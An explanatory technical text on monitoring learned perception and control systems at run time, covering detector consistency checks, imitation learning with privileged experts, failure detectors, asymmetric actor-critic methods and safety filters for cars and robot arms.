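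These rules can catch confident errors, which the entropy cannot. Suppose the detector gives "car" a probability of 0.9 in one image and "bicycle" 0.9 for the same object in the next. The object cannot be both, so in at least one image the correct class has a probability of 0.1 or less, and the loss is at least 2.303. The total loss over the two images is at least 2.408. If the remaining 0.1 in each image all goes to one other class, the two entropies add up to only 0.650. The minimum loss holds however badly calibrated the detector is, as long as the software correctly matched the object between the images.

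Kang and colleagues checked 50 random alarms from each of six rules by hand and found that between 88% and 100% pointed to real errors in the model's output. In the street video, some of these errors were in detections more confident than about 94% of all detections. But the precision of the alarms doesn't measure how many errors the rules missed. A detector that labels a cyclist as a bollard in every image, or never detects the cyclist, is perfectly consistent. The lidar comparison can expose such persistent errors if the lidar's own detector has found the cyclist.

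Some rules can also only raise an alarm late. The lidar comparison needs only the current readings, so it can raise an alarm immediately. The rule about disappearing cars can't raise one until the detector has found the car again.

### Labels that arrive too late

In many applications the label arrives eventually. A bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer complains, and of a loan default only months after the lending decision, as Leest and colleagues point out. A car company can send recorded images to human reviewers and get their labels hours or days later.

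Offline labelling can use later sensor frames to supply labels sooner. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when a faint shape appears 60 metres ahead, and the detector gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.1. Two seconds later the shape is 30 metres away and clearly a person. Software can trace it back through the recording and label the earlier image, where the loss turns out to have been 2.303. By then the car has used up half the distance it had for braking. (Forecasts of what other road users will do get their labels in a similar way, from what those people do next.)

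Late labels are still useful for retraining. When a detector missed a car in one frame of a video, Kang and colleagues' software could infer the missing box from the frames before and after it. They retrained a detector with these automatic labels on 1,000 extra frames of a street at night, three quarters of which had triggered the rule that flags disappearing cars. The detector's score on a standard accuracy measure rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100, with no new human labels.

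Labelling software can't use later images to correct a mistake it makes at every distance, so a company also needs human reviewers. They should check a random sample, because the images that triggered an alarm don't show how often the monitor missed an error. With 400 independent images, they can measure an accuracy of about 90% with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Software can do some of this labelling, and *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes a way to limit the share of its labels that are wrong, although the guarantee does not cover data that has shifted. Human labels contain mistakes too. Some of the apparent false alarms in Keser and Knoll's tests came from images in which annotators had overlooked objects that the detector had found. An audit like this can lead a company to retrain the detector or keep its cars off foggy roads, but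 it comes too late to make a car brake for a pedestrian.

### Stored solutions and proof checkers

One common reward for training language models on mathematics compares the model's final answer with a label, the solution stored with the problem. This reward cannot be computed at run time because a user's new question has no stored solution. Another reward comes from a proof checker, a program that tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. The checker needs only the statement and the proof, so it can also be used at run time, before the user relies on the result. But it works only for questions that a person or the model has translated into formal language. If the translation is wrong, the checker may accept a valid proof of a different theorem from the one the user asked about.

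## Objectives that need an expert's actions

When engineers train a driving policy to copy human drivers, the label for each situation is whatever the human did. The imitation loss measures the distance between the policy's action and the expert's in the same situation, for example as a squared difference in steering:

ℓ(s, π) = (π(o) − π*(s))²

A driving policy can be trained to minimize the loss (π(o) − π*(s))², where s is the situation, o is what the policy senses of it, π(o) is the policy's action and π*(s) is the expert's. If steering ranges from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), a policy that steers 0.10 where the human steered 0.16 has a loss of 0.0036. This loss can't be computed on the road because π*(s) is missing. A recording of a human at the same junction last week is a poor replacement because the traffic was different.

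The loss can be misleading even when the expert's action is available. Suppose a box is lying in the lane and the human steers −0.3 to pass it on the left. A policy that steers 0.3 to pass it on the right has a squared-error loss of 0.36, while a policy that drives straight into the box has a loss of 0.09. If half the drivers in the training data pass on each side, the steering angle with the lowest average loss is 0, which hits the box. Engineers therefore often use generative policies, which learn a distribution of actions and sample one from it. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), such policies behave more randomly at run time than earlier ones, so a monitor can't just check for one expected action.

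### Asking about the learner's own mistakes

Ordinary imitation learning measures the loss only in situations that the expert encountered. A driving policy that drifts towards the kerb soon reaches situations that a good driver rarely visits, and it has few examples of how to recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a task with T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and a policy that departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the expert's situations. They show that the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the excess can reach 10, although the policy would make only 0.1 errors on average if one error never led to another.

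The limit is much lower, u·T·ε, if ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. Here u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert acts from then on. If u is 3, the limit in the same example is 0.3.

To train for this second kind of error, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
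2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Ordinary imitation of a human player did not improve with more data, because most of the human's laps were alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each using about one lap of data, the kart no longer fell off.

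DAgger makes the imitation loss computable in situations the learner itself reaches, but only while an expert is available to supply the right action. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that constant querying exhausts people, and that people steer badly when the car doesn't respond to their steering, which makes their actions poor labels.

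### Experts that are programs

An expert that is a program does not get tired, but it can supply actions for the imitation loss on every drive only if the car can provide the input it needs. In another of Ross and colleagues' tests, the expert was a planner for a Super Mario game that read the game's internal state and could simulate the exact consequences of each button press. No such planner exists for a street, so one cannot be installed in a car to compute the loss.

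*Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to driving in CARLA, an open-source simulator. They first trained a teacher on about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. The teacher reads an exact map of the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians around the car, and predicts waypoints, which are the positions where the car should be over the next few moments. They then trained a student to predict the same waypoints from a single front camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". The student's loss is the sum of the absolute differences between its waypoints and the teacher's.

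The teacher can answer in any situation the student reaches, and for commands that the student was not given. In a car turning left, for example, it can also give the waypoints for a sudden right turn. Chen and colleagues measured how much each ability helped on one set of test routes:

| Student's training | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Copies the autopilot directly | 20% |
| Copies the teacher on recorded drives | 16% |
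| Also asks the teacher in situations it reaches itself | 64% |
| Copies the teacher's answers to all commands on recorded drives | 96% |
| Uses both | 100% |

The teacher helps so much because the engineers can consult it freely, which they can do only in a simulator. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of cheating "is difficult in the physical world". Later work kept the design. *Coaching a Teachable Student* (2023) uses a teacher with exact knowledge of lanes, obstacles and traffic lights, and *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) lists several more CARLA experts of this type, some hand-written and one trained with rewards. (Engineers train walking robots with similar teachers.)

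Chen and colleagues tried something close to estimating the map from the car's camera and giving the estimate to the teacher. They trained one network to predict the map from the image and another, built like the teacher, to drive from the predicted map. The pair completed 30% to 39% of the routes, or 58% to 65% after training on more varied data, while the ordinary student completed all of them. Slightly unfamiliar images were enough to produce wrong maps. A monitor that used the teacher in this way would compare the student with a worse driver, and many of its alarms would come from the teacher's mistakes.

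### When the expert knows too much

An expert that reads the simulator's state can also leave the student with a loss that more training cannot remove, as with the walking robot's undetected foot contacts. Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian in one of every ten otherwise identical situations. The expert stops if the pedestrian is there and otherwise drives past at 10 metres per second. The student can't tell the cases apart. Under a squared loss, its best choice is 9 metres per second, a speed the expert never chooses, and its average loss is 0.1 × 9² + 0.9 × 1² = 9. Under an absolute loss like Chen and colleagues', its best choice is 10 metres per second, so it never slows down for the pedestrian.

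Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, address this by giving the expert less information. They distinguish three mismatches, which they call asymmetries:

- **Visibility:** the expert reacts to people and vehicles that the student cannot see.
- **Uncertainty:** the expert knows other vehicles' exact speeds and accelerations, so it can safely leave small margins that are dangerous for a student with noisy estimates.
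- **Intent:** the expert follows a detailed route, while the student receives only a single target point some distance ahead.

For the first mismatch, they made the expert ignore traffic lights outside the student's camera view, as well as road users outside that view once weather and time of day were taken into account. They also limited the expert's speed to that of nearby traffic when this was below the posted limit, because the student may not have seen the sign. An expert that only ignored the hidden pedestrian would always drive past the van at full speed, so for the second mismatch they made it more cautious. It brakes near visible hazards even without a predicted collision, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across their path.

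The comparison between the old and new experts used their students' driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by an infraction score. The infraction score starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor below 1 for each infraction, such as a collision or running a red light. If that factor were always 0.7, a car that completed 80% of its route with two infractions would score 80 × 0.7² = 39.2 out of 100.

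The student's design and the amount of training data stayed the same. One benchmark, Longest6 v2, has 36 routes of about two kilometres, and the other, Bench2Drive, has 220 routes of about 150 metres. The students' scores are averages over three training runs:

| Driving score | Old expert | Restricted expert |
|---|---|---|
| Student, Longest6 v2 | 22.51 | 34.05 |
| Student, Bench2Drive | 83.56 | 84.94 |
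| Expert itself, Longest6 v2 | 73 | 73 |
| Expert itself, Bench2Drive | 97.0 | 96.8 |

The student improved by half on the long routes, although its expert's driving score was no higher. The expert did drive differently, completing more of the short routes without an infraction (96.6% against 92.3%) and covering less of the long ones (93% against 100%). The experiment also combined the visibility and uncertainty changes, so some of the student's gain may have come from copying a more careful driver rather than one with less hidden information.

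To address the third mismatch, Nguyen and colleagues changed the student. They removed a component that gave the target point too much influence, and supplied the previous and next target points as well as the current one. This raised the scores to 42.13 and 89.29. With more data and better sensors, their best student reached 62 on the long routes, still 11 points below the expert. They attribute most of the remaining gap to the limits of copying, such as compounding errors, and suggest DAgger as one remedy. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still lists the mismatch between learner and expert among the field's open problems.

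The restricted expert cannot run on a real road either. It ignores objects the cameras can't see, but it still needs the exact positions of the ones they can see. If engineers gave it the car's own detections instead, it would become a second planner, and its disagreements with the policy might be worth monitoring. But a cyclist that the detector missed would also be missing from this planner's input.

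### Predicting disagreement

Engineers can train a classifier to predict whether an expert would disagree with the driving policy when there is no expert in the car. Zhang and Cho did this with SafeDAgger in a car-racing simulator with other traffic. Their expert was a rule-based program that used the positions and speeds of the other cars, while the policy had only a front camera. The classifier, which they call a safety policy, learned to recognise situations in which the policy's steering differed from the expert's by more than 0.05, or 2.5% of the full steering range (a squared difference of 0.0025). About 22% of the initial training examples were unsafe by this standard.

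The classifier needs the expert's steering only during training. When it predicted a large disagreement, it handed control to the expert. With this arrangement, a policy trained only by ordinary imitation completed its test laps perfectly, and the expert drove 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with traffic. Zhang and Cho also used the classifier to choose which training situations to ask the expert about, which greatly reduced the number of queries. After three rounds, the policy drove perfectly without the expert.

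These results show that the combination worked, but Zhang and Cho don't report how often the classifier missed disagreements or raised false alarms. The fallback was also unusually good because the expert knew the simulator's state. On a road, a human would have to take over within moments.

The classifier's training target is also incomplete, because it counts only steering and ignores the brake. If the policy drives straight towards a stationary car and the expert would have steered straight but braked, the measured disagreement is zero. In Zhang and Cho's sample images, the classifier seems to have reacted mainly to other cars and sharp bends, so its output is partly an estimate of how difficult the road is. Because its input comes from the policy's own image-processing layers, it cannot react to a pedestrian who is not represented in them.

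*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts task failure instead of disagreement with an expert, using only the sequence of actions a robot's policy outputs. Those actions can show hesitation or drift off task before a failure is visible, and the alarms in the paper's tests came that early. Failure is closer to what a safeguard should prevent, since a robot can act differently from an expert and still complete the task.

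### Comparing the policy with a human at the wheel

A car company can also run the policy in the background while a human drives. The computer records what the policy would have done and compares it with what the human does. The expert's action is then available even on a public road, so the car can compute a loss on steering exactly and almost immediately. A loss on waypoints takes longer, because the human's waypoints are the places the car reaches over the next few moments.

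But this measures the policy only in the situations that the human's driving leads to. Suppose the policy steers very slightly too far left at every step. While it runs in the background, its loss stays small, because the human keeps the car centred and each error starts from the middle of the lane. If the policy were driving, the same errors would add up and take the car out of the lane. This accumulation of errors is the reason for Ross and colleagues' T²ε limit. DAgger with a human expert covers the situations that the policy's driving leads to, but the human's steering has no effect on the car. Neither arrangement provides a good driver's natural reactions to the policy's mistakes.

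Differences in driving style also raise the loss. If the human waits behind a bus that the policy would have passed safely, the loss counts this as a disagreement, and nobody learns how the pass would have gone. Running the policy in the background while a human drives can help a company decide whether to deploy it, but once the policy drives alone, there are no human actions to compare with its own.

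A third arrangement lets the policy drive while a human supervises and takes over when necessary. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) describes an earlier method of this type, HG-DAgger (for "human-gated"), and notes that it requires one person to watch each robot continuously. A takeover is a partial label, which shows that the supervisor found the situation unacceptable and supplies the human's actions from then on, with the car responding normally. It doesn't show what the human would have done a second or two earlier, when the policy probably made its mistake.

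Periods without a takeover are harder to interpret. The supervisor may have agreed with the policy, tolerated a clumsy manoeuvre or been looking elsewhere. Software that records zero loss for these periods has the same flaw as the agents that counted a hidden reward as zero. Takeovers measure the supervisor's tolerance and attention, so a company's figures would improve if its supervisors grew bored.

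Takeovers can still provide useful training data. In Lee and colleagues' own method, the robot decides when to ask for help, and the expert then finishes the task from that point. In a test with a real robot and a human expert, the resulting policy loaded bread into a toaster in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 16 of 20 for a policy trained on the same number of ordinary demonstrations.

### Testing the policy's own plan

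To decide when the robot should ask, Lee and colleagues put the policy's action into the training loss in place of the expert's. With the steering loss at the start of this section, that would be useless, because (π(o) − π(o))² is always zero. It can work with a diffusion policy, a generative policy that learns to remove noise from actions. During training, the software adds random noise ε to the expert's action sequence a, and the network f tries to recover the noise. In its simplest form, the loss is

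L(o, a) = E‖ε − f(o, √αₖ·a + √(1 − αₖ)·ε, k)‖²

where k is the noise level, αₖ determines how much of the original action remains, and the average runs over many random noises and levels. (Lee and colleagues' network predicts a combination of the noise and the action, but the principle is the same.) At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until it has a plan. The monitor then adds fresh noise to that plan and checks how well the network can remove it again.

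The loss is usually about as low in familiar situations as it was in training. In unfamiliar situations, the network often fails to recover noise even from a plan it has just produced. The robot asks for help when the loss exceeds nearly all the training losses (usually 99% of them) for one or two consecutive steps.

Lee and colleagues compared this with an ensemble, a group of five policies whose disagreement serves as the alarm. They used simulated robot arms with policies that failed about half the time, and ran 100 episodes per task. The table gives the share of failed episodes with an alarm and the share of successful episodes with a false alarm:

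| Task | Diffusion loss: failures detected | Diffusion loss: false alarms | Ensemble: failures detected | Ensemble: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88% | 23% | 81% | 69% |
| Pushing, one expert | 83% | 8% | 100% | 89% |
| Pushing, two experts | 100% | 48% | 29% | 10% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68% | 18% | 22% | 73% |

In the task with two experts, one turned the object clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Policies that have learned both solutions can disagree even when each has a good plan, so their disagreement is a poor warning. The diffusion loss avoids this problem because either plan can have a low loss. Its high rate of false alarms there may be due partly to the threshold, which Lee and colleagues set at the 90th percentile of training losses for that task.

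An alarm at any point in a failed episode counted as a detection, so some alarms may have come too late to help. In one plugging episode, though, the robot asked for help after 9.1 seconds, as the charger began to slip. With a competing method, it didn't ask until 14.7 seconds, after it had dropped the charger.

A false alarm in training only produces an unnecessary demonstration, but on a motorway it could cause an unnecessary stop. The loss can also miss mistakes, because it measures whether the policy's plan is normal for that policy. If a driving policy has learned to ignore cyclists, its plan to continue straight ahead may register as normal even when an expert would brake hard.

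### Recognising unfamiliar situations

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of scores in a system called FAIL-Detect. All of them use only successful runs, so engineers don't have to collect examples of every possible failure. The most consistent score came from a separate network rather than from the policy's own loss. This network learns to transform observations from successful runs into random noise with a standard bell-shaped distribution. If z is the result for a new observation, the score is |z|², the squared distance from the centre of that distribution. Unfamiliar observations tend to end up further from the centre than familiar ones.

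The system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that is set from other successful runs and changes during the task. Xu and colleagues tested it on simulated tasks, such as placing a square on a peg, and on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm. It averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, compared with 50% for guessing. Those figures use the best score in each setting, so engineers who had to choose one score in advance could do no better and would probably do worse.

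The network that computes |z|² doesn't receive the policy's planned action, so if the policy makes a bad decision in a familiar scene, the score can rise only once the consequences are visible. In the tests, it often jumped just as an object slipped from the gripper. That may be early enough to save a folding task, but a self-driving car could hit a pedestrian before the score rises.

An unfamiliar scene can also be harmless. Xu and colleagues gave the robot a green towel after training it with white and grey ones. In real-robot tests with changes like this, most scores did worse when their thresholds came from ordinary runs, and some marked nearly every successful run as a failure. Thresholds from successful runs under the new conditions worked better, but a car in its first snowstorm has no such runs. Xu and colleagues add that many of the successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms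 may have been reasonable.

The same problem affects any detector that treats departure from normal runs as failure, including the one for surgical robots in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026). *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) proposes a second stage, in which a vision-language model examines each anomaly and discards the harmless ones. That model could dismiss the green towel as harmless, but it has to judge on its own whether a deviation threatens the task, and if it wrongly dismisses a real failure, the system raises no alarm.

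## Objectives and training aids that use simulator state

The CARLA experts read exact positions from the simulator. Engineers can give such privileged state to a teacher policy, a critic or the reward function. If the teacher uses it, the student's imitation loss can't be computed on the road, but the task's reward doesn't change. A critic that uses it helps the algorithm improve the policy but isn't part of the objective. Of the three uses, only a reward that reads privileged state makes the expected return impossible to compute from the running system's sensor data.

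Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, used privileged state in all three places. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a block and move it to a given position in the air. The policy received only images from a camera that also measured depth. The simulator could check the block's exact position, and the reward was 1 if the block was within a small distance of its goal and 0 otherwise. For comparison, Pinto and colleagues also trained an expert on the simulator's full state and used DAgger to train another policy to copy it.

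### The asymmetric actor-critic

An actor-critic algorithm trains two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return that will follow an action. The critic is useful because a reward that stays at 0 until the block arrives gives no indication of which earlier movements helped. In the asymmetric version, the two networks receive different inputs:

1. The simulator holds the full state s, including the positions and velocities of the arm and the block, and renders an image o of it.
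2. The actor π receives o and a picture of the goal, and outputs an action a.
3. The simulator carries out the action, and the software stores the state, the image, the action, the reward r, the next state s′ and the next image o′.
4. The critic Q learns to reduce (Q(s, a) − y)², where y = r + γ·Q(s′, π(o′)) is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step.
5. The actor learns to output actions that raise Q(s, π(o)).

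For the last step, the algorithm works out how Q would respond to a small change in the action, and how the action would respond to a small change in each of the actor's parameters θ. It multiplies the two:

∇J ≈ E[∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇_θ π(o)], with a = π(o)

If moving the gripper slightly to the left would raise Q, the algorithm changes the actor's parameters so that it moves the gripper further left when it receives similar images. The actor never receives s. The critic is only used to update the actor's parameters, so engineers can leave it out of the robot once training ends.

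Pinto and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and tested them on a real arm. With the asymmetric critic, the arm succeeded in all five trials of each of three tasks: picking up a block, pushing it forward and moving it across a table. When the critic also received only images, the arm failed every trial. The policy trained to imitate the privileged expert succeeded in three of the five trials of the first task and failed every trial of the other two, perhaps because the expert relied on information that the images lacked.

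A monitor on the real robot arm could not compute the reward because it would lack the block's exact position. In some simulated tests, Pinto and colleagues had one layer of the actor predict the full state from the image, which sped up training. Engineers could use the same prediction to estimate the reward at run time, but an error in it could mislead both the actor and the monitor.

### What the critic has to see

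The camera in those experiments had an almost complete view of the scene. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, examined tasks in which the policy needs its memory, because no single observation is enough. For a policy that chooses actions at random with learned probabilities, the standard formula for improving it is

∇J = E[Σₜ γᵗ · Q(hₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)]

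Here hₜ is the history of observations and actions, as in the formal test for computability. The formula raises the probability of actions with high values, and those values must be conditioned on the history. A critic given only the state can therefore bias training.

One of Baisero and Amato's test tasks has a fork with heaven on one side and hell on the other, and a priest elsewhere who reveals which is which. Suppose heaven is worth 10 and hell −10. An agent that has visited the priest earns 10, while one that hasn't must guess and earns 0 on average. The state consists of the agent's position and heaven's position, so it is the same whether or not the agent has visited the priest. If half the agents at the fork have visited, a critic that sees only the state gives all of them a value of 5, so the visit appears to add nothing and the agent has little reason to learn to make it. The value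 also depends on how much time has passed, because agents that reach the fork early have had no chance to visit the priest. Baisero and Amato prove that a single value for each state is generally ill-defined for this reason.

They solve the problem by giving the critic both the history and the state, because

E[V(h, s) | h] = V(h)

The average of V(h, s) over the states that fit the history, weighted by their probabilities, equals the value of the history. At the fork, this critic can output 10 after a visit and 0 without one. In tests on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each setting, the agent learned the two heaven-and-hell tasks only with this critic. The critic that saw only the state was competitive on one of the eight. That state-only critic is unbiased if each observation reveals the whole state and the policy uses only the latest observation, conditions that Baisero and Amato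 say effectively held in Pinto and colleagues' tasks.

### Hidden ice on a bend

A critic that sees the history and the state looks like an ideal monitor, because it predicts trouble before it happens. Suppose a car approaches a bend that has a 0.1 chance of being icy, and no sensor on the car can detect the ice. If the policy drives on as usual, its expected return is −50 on ice and 10 on a dry road. In the simulator, the privileged critic outputs −50 or 10, depending on which kind of road the simulator has created. On a real road, the car has only the history:

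V(h) = 0.1 × (−50) + 0.9 × 10 = 4

With an alarm threshold of 0, the privileged critic would raise an alarm before every icy bend and no dry one. The run-time value is 4 before every bend, so it would never raise an alarm. That value is the best estimate the car can make, and its typical error is 18. Raising the threshold to 5 would make the car stop before every bend, and nine out of ten of those stops would be unnecessary.

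The unbiased critic works in training because the algorithm averages over many bends, where the values −50 and 10 have the same average effect on the policy as a value of 4. Baisero and Amato argue that the critic doesn't even need the true state. In theory, a state drawn at random with the probabilities that the history implies would work just as well. The training software could give the critic the input "ice" at a random tenth of these bends, regardless of where the ice was. A monitor that used randomly drawn states in this way would stop the car at a random tenth of the bends.

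The estimate improves if the record contains some evidence of the ice. If p is the probability of ice, the value is 10 − 60p, which is negative when p exceeds one sixth. A thermometer reading that raised p to 0.3 would lower the value to −8 and trigger the alarm.

Engineers can therefore keep the privileged critic at run time if they also train a network to estimate the probability of each hidden state. The algorithm in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines the two during training. It averages the critic's values over an approximate belief state before it updates the policy, to limit the number of episodes that training needs. A monitor could compute the same average on the road, and without a thermometer it would still be 4 before the bend.

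### How much the missing information matters

A running system has to compress its full record into a limited memory, which may lose information. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, call this memory the agent state, z. Aliasing occurs when records that imply different probabilities for the hidden state lead to the same z. Suppose the walking robot slipped three seconds ago but remembers only the last second. Its full record implies a 0.8 chance of ice, while its memory implies only 0.1.

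Lambrechts and colleagues compare upper limits on a critic's error after a finite amount of training. A critic that sees only z has an extra term in its limit:

ε_alias = 2/(1 − γ) · ‖E[Σₖ γᵏᵐ · d(b̂ₖₘ, bₖₘ)]‖

Here m is the number of steps the critic looks ahead in each update, b is the belief state given the full record, and b̂ is the belief state given z alone. The distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that b and b̂ give to any event, so it is 0.7 in the robot's case. The outer bars denote a root-mean-square average over situations.

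The extra term arises because the critic learns partly from its own later estimates, as in step 4 of the procedure above. Learning this way is correct only if the critic's input contains everything needed to predict what comes next. The memory z doesn't always contain that, but z and the state s together do, so the term disappears when the critic also receives s. The proof assumes linear critics and a fixed rule for updating the memory. Lambrechts and colleagues add that another error, from fitting the policy update to the privileged critic's values, may be larger. Their result explains why giving the critic the state can help, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

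If a company trains an ordinary critic on z alone for run-time use, the extra term may make its values wrong even by the standard of what z contains. The company could avoid the extra term by fitting the run-time critic to the outputs of an accurate privileged critic, because the average of those outputs over all situations with the same z is the right value for z. The run-time critic still couldn't recover the slip that the robot has forgotten.

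The critic doesn't need the whole simulator state either. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that any signal i that depends on the state leaves the policy update unbiased, because the average of Q(h, i, a) given the history and the action is Q(h, a). An engineer could use an extra camera in the laboratory, for example. To find out whether a signal is useful, Ebi and colleagues train critics with and without it, and compare how well they predict the return G:

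gain = average of [(Q(h, a) − G)² − (Q(h, i, a) − G)²]

In the ice example, with perfect critics, a signal that revealed the ice would have a gain of 18² = 324. Ebi and colleagues propose this test for choosing training signals, but the gain also measures how much a run-time value loses without the signal. Engineers could therefore use it to decide which sensor to add to the car. They would have to treat rare dangers separately, because the gain is an average. If only one bend in 10,000 were icy, the gain would be about 0.36, even though each crash would be just as bad.

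On twelve benchmark tasks, critics given well-chosen partial signals often, but not always, matched or outperformed critics given the full state. In a separate synthetic test, the reward depended almost entirely on two of five state features, neither of which the policy could see. The total score was about 106,000 without privileged signals, 123,000 when the critic saw those two features and the two that the policy saw, and 119,000 when the critic saw all five. The difference between the last two scores is weak evidence that less information is better, because the standard deviation between runs was about 18,000.

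### Inferring hidden properties from motion

Some hidden facts leave traces in the way a robot moves. Engineers who train walking robots often start with a teacher that receives the exact ground friction and payload from the simulator. They then train a student that receives only recent joint readings and motor commands. Joonho Lee and colleagues used a student that copies its teacher in a 2020 controller for a four-legged robot. Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method that Kumar and colleagues published in 2021, keeps the privileged policy and replaces its hidden input. During training, one network μ compresses the true properties e into a short list of numbers, and another network φ learns to predict that list from recent motion by minimizing

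‖φ(recent states and actions) − μ(e)‖²

On the real robot, φ supplies the policy's missing input. The loss itself can't be computed there, because e is missing.

This can work because hidden properties change how the robot responds to its own commands. If a 12-kilogram robot pushes itself forward with a net force of 60 newtons, it should accelerate at 5 metres per second squared with no payload. If it accelerates at only 4, its total mass must be 60/4 = 15 kilograms, so it is carrying 3 kilograms. The robot can therefore compute its payload from its record of commands and motion, even though no sensor measures the payload directly.

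Friction is harder to infer, because its value may not affect the robot's motion until the robot pushes hard against the ground. A foot that presses down with 100 newtons can push sideways with up to 70 newtons on dry ground (a friction coefficient of 0.7) and 10 newtons on ice (0.1). If the robot walks gently and never pushes sideways with more than 8 newtons, its feet hold and it moves the same way on both surfaces. A push of 40 newtons would reveal the ice, but the robot might first push that hard when somebody shoves it. If one surface in ten is icy, a network trained with squared error to predict friction from the gentle walk would output 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.64, which is close to the value for dry ground. A car could test the road under its wheels by braking lightly, but this wouldn't reveal ice on a bend 50 metres ahead.

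Cai and colleagues prove that a student can replace its teacher if the previous hidden state, the last action and the new observation together determine the current hidden state, and the first observation reveals the initial state. The student can then learn to decode the state step by step, and the number of training episodes it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the task. If each reward is between 0 and 1, an episode has H steps, and the chance of any decoding error during an episode is at most ε, the student's expected total reward is at most H·ε below the teacher's. With 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.001, the gap is at most 1 point out of a possible 1,000.

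This guarantee applies only to the average, so the student can still have serious blind spots. If ice occurs in one episode out of 1,000 and the student never recognises it, ε is only 0.001.

When the condition fails, copying a teacher can produce a poor policy even with unlimited data, as with the pedestrian hidden behind the van. Cai and colleagues construct a task with one step, two states, two observations and two actions. The student can fall short of the best policy available to it by almost (1 − κ)/4, where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the observations distinguish the states. If κ is 0.2, the shortfall can be almost 0.2, when the largest possible reward is 1.

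### Safety filters under hidden conditions

A safety filter checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces any that is likely to lead to a failure. Some filters predict failures with a world model, a network that compresses sensor data into a latent state and predicts how actions will change that state. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested such filters on dangers that a colour camera can't see.

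In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. During training, an infrared camera supplied the correct labels. One filter used only the colour camera at run time, while another used both cameras. Both learned the score

Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′)}

where z is now the latent state, z′ is the latent state after action a, and ℓ(z) is negative if a classifier judges the wax too hot. The score is the lowest safety margin that the robot will reach if it takes action a and then the best actions available. Unlike a sum of rewards, it doesn't let many good steps compensate for one disaster.

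The robot lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials with both cameras, but left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone. The filter often intervened, but its fallback behaviour didn't help because it hadn't learned to lift the pan. In one recorded sequence, the colour-only world model predicted overheating even while the robot was lifting the pan away.

Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this weakness. A classifier using colour images correctly judged whether the wax was too hot 87% of the time, but most of the images showed safe wax, and its balanced accuracy was only 63%. Kim and colleagues also estimated mutual information, which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the label. The colour image removed about 22% of the uncertainty and the infrared image about 80%.

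They then trained a world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. With this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model had apparently learned that lifting prevents overheating, but it still couldn't determine how hot the wax was, and the colour image removed only about 15% of the uncertainty. On an infrared brightness scale where overheating began at 0.75, the filter intervened at 0.52 on average (standard deviation 0.21), while the filter with both cameras intervened at 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07).

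In the other experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The camera could show a spill only after it had begun. In 50 trials with a filled bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger did so only once. Kim and colleagues then used these trials to set each filter's threshold so that it would allow about 12% of spills. The filter with the touch sensor blocked any action sequence with a predicted spill probability of at least 0.24, but the camera-only filter had to use 0.02. In 50 new trials with each kind of bottle, the filters allowed the robot to pour this often:

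| Bottle | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Filled | 14% | 14% |
| Empty | 18% | 60% |

The camera-only filter came close to its target by blocking most pours, whether or not the bottle contained rice, because it couldn't detect the rice.

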